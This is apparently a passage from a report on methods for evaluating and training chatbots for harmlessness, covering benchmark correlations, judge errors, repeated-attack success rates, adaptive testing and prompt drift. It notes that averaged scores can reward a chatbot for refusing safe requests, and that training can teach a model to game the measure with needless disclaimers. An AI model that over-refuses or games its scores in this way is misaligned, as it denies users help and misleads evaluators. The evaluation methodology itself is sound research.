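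Scoring components separately matters more than adding raters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single trait explained 47 percent of the variation in models' scores across the eight benchmarks, while three traits explained 77 percent. They call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but treat these names as summaries that still need validation. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with a test of answering safe requests. An average of these three tests would give refusing twice the weight of answering, so a chatbot could improve its average by refusing more of everything.

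The evaluator must also score both chatbots by the same rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* gives the example of attacks that succeed 1 percent of the time. An evaluator who tries each attack once will find a success rate of 1 percent, but one who tries it 392 times and counts any success will find a rate of 98 percent. The chapter also describes an experiment in which Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up and no special attack. They got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83 percent of the prompts.

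Automatic judges can distort a comparison even when the rule is the same. If a judge catches a share h of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then:

measured harm rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two chatbots both give harmful answers 5 percent of the time, and the judge catches 90 percent of those answers. It wrongly flags 2 percent of A's harmless answers but 10 percent of B's, perhaps because B writes longer refusals that repeat the dangerous request. The measured rates are 6.4 percent for A and 14 percent for B. Testing more prompts wouldn't fix this error, so people need to check the judge's verdicts on each chatbot separately.

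Modeling the raters adds little if the evaluator has assigned answers to them at random, but it is worthwhile when she has to combine results from teams that rated different chatbots. Item response theory can help when the chatbots answered different prompts, because a plain average would give an advantage to the chatbot with the easier prompts. Both corrections make the result harder for a buyer to check.

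Collecting 100 ratings for every answer is usually wasteful. The hospital could start with a pilot in which 100 people rate 50 answers, at a cost of about $2,400, to check whether patients and doctors prefer different chatbots before it chooses one. If they don't, it can spend the rest of its money on more prompts. It can also base the prompts on questions its own patients ask, which makes the prompts hard for a developer to train on.

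### Tracking over time

To measure whether chatbots are becoming safer, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same. She needs a stable definition of harmlessness, old answers to mix into each new batch, and some prompts that every generation of models receives. Estimating a trait is most useful here, because it can put scores from different sets of prompts on one scale.

It can also reduce the number of prompts needed for frequent testing. In adaptive testing, a program chooses each prompt based on how the chatbot handled the previous ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten such prompts, 97 to 99 percent fewer than the full set, could estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, the errors were 18 to 34 percent smaller than with ten random prompts. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.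 An evaluator who can run 50 prompts might prefer to draw them at random, since that method is easier to explain and developers can't predict which prompts will come up.

Stored answers can also reveal whether a company has quietly changed the model behind a service. The same researchers collected new answers from 16 services on 500 prompts each and compared them with old ones. They identified 13 of the 14 distinct models.

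Prompts wear out as models improve. In a Rasch model, the standard error of a model's trait score is:

standard error = 1/√(sum of P × (1 − P) over all prompts)

If a model passes each of 100 prompts half the time, the standard error is 0.20. If it passes each one 98 percent of the time, the standard error rises to 0.71, so the test becomes much worse at distinguishing the best models. An evaluator should add harder prompts before this happens, and run both the old and new prompts on the same models for a while to link the scores from the two sets.

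Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* lists drift in the difficulty of prompts and drift in the concept itself as practical problems that researchers have barely begun to address. Drift in the concept is harder to handle for a disputed trait. If people stop thinking that a referral to a doctor is enough, scores based on an old definition will stay consistent but no longer measure what people mean by harmlessness. The evaluator can write a new definition and apply it to the stored answers, but having five raters rescore each of 3,000 answers would take another 480 hours.

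Using a new panel each year can create a false trend if the evaluator has no stored answers to compare with the new panel's. Grades that depend on other models, as AILuminate's do, can also create a false trend. Publishing the spread of opinion every year is useful if the panel keeps the same mix of people, but it costs too much to do for every model update.

### A training signal

Developers also use harmlessness ratings to train chatbots. Stanford University (2026) reports that the makers of the best-known models now employ psychologists and psychiatrists to guide this work in mental health. Training needs many ratings. One person making 250 comparisons a shift would need 168 working days to complete the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's first round of data collection.

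Developers can save money by collecting one rating per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who argued that for training data, labeling more items is usually better than labeling the same items repeatedly. That advice makes sense when errors are random, but for a disputed trait, it leaves the developer unable to tell whether conflicting labels come from carelessness or from different ideas of harm.

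Jafari and colleagues argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that averaging the ratings of experts with competing philosophies could make a chatbot's behavior unpredictable or incoherent. Suppose half the raters reward a refusal to discuss the antidepressant and half reward an explanation. Both responses then get the same average score, so a small change in the woman's wording might decide which she gets. This is plausible, but disagreement among raters is only indirect evidence of how training would affect the chatbot.

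For a developer training a chatbot, the best practice is to write a definition of harmlessness and score its components separately. She can then decide openly how much helpfulness to give up to reduce harm. She can use disagreement between raters to find cases the definition needs to settle, or train separate predictors for groups with different views and write a rule for combining them. Separate predictors keep minority views in the system, but they cost more and make it harder to explain why the chatbot learned what it did. Correcting for how strict each rater is takes little work and helps when raters give scores, but is mostly unnecessary when they choose between two answers.

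Gaming is a greater danger in training than in any other use of a harmlessness score, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including needless disclaimers. Developers should therefore use different prompts, judges and raters for the release test than for training. Otherwise, a high score may only show that the model learned to exploit flaws in the training measure.

| Use | Practices that fit | Money and delay | Opacity and gaming | What goes wrong with other practices |
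|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release threshold | One written definition, with a limit for each component and thousands of prompts | Slow to agree on; expert review is expensive | Easy to explain; developers will train to the limits unless the prompts are secret | A trait score can ignore severity; an average can hide a dangerous failure |
| Comparison of models | Separate components, the same prompts, and a few randomly assigned raters per answer | About $14,400 for 30,000 ordinary ratings | Easy to check; private prompts make gaming harder | One total can reward needless refusal; 100 raters per answer leave too few prompts |
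| Tracking over time | A stable definition, stored answers, and a trait estimate linked by shared prompts | Cheap to repeat; expensive to rescore after a change of definition | Harder to explain; very short tests are easier to memorize | New panels and relative grades can create false trends |
| Training signal | A written definition with separate components, and disagreement used to improve it | Tens of thousands of ratings, or an automatic judge that people have checked | Hard to trace what the chatbot learned; very open to gaming | Averaging rival views may produce inconsistent behavior |
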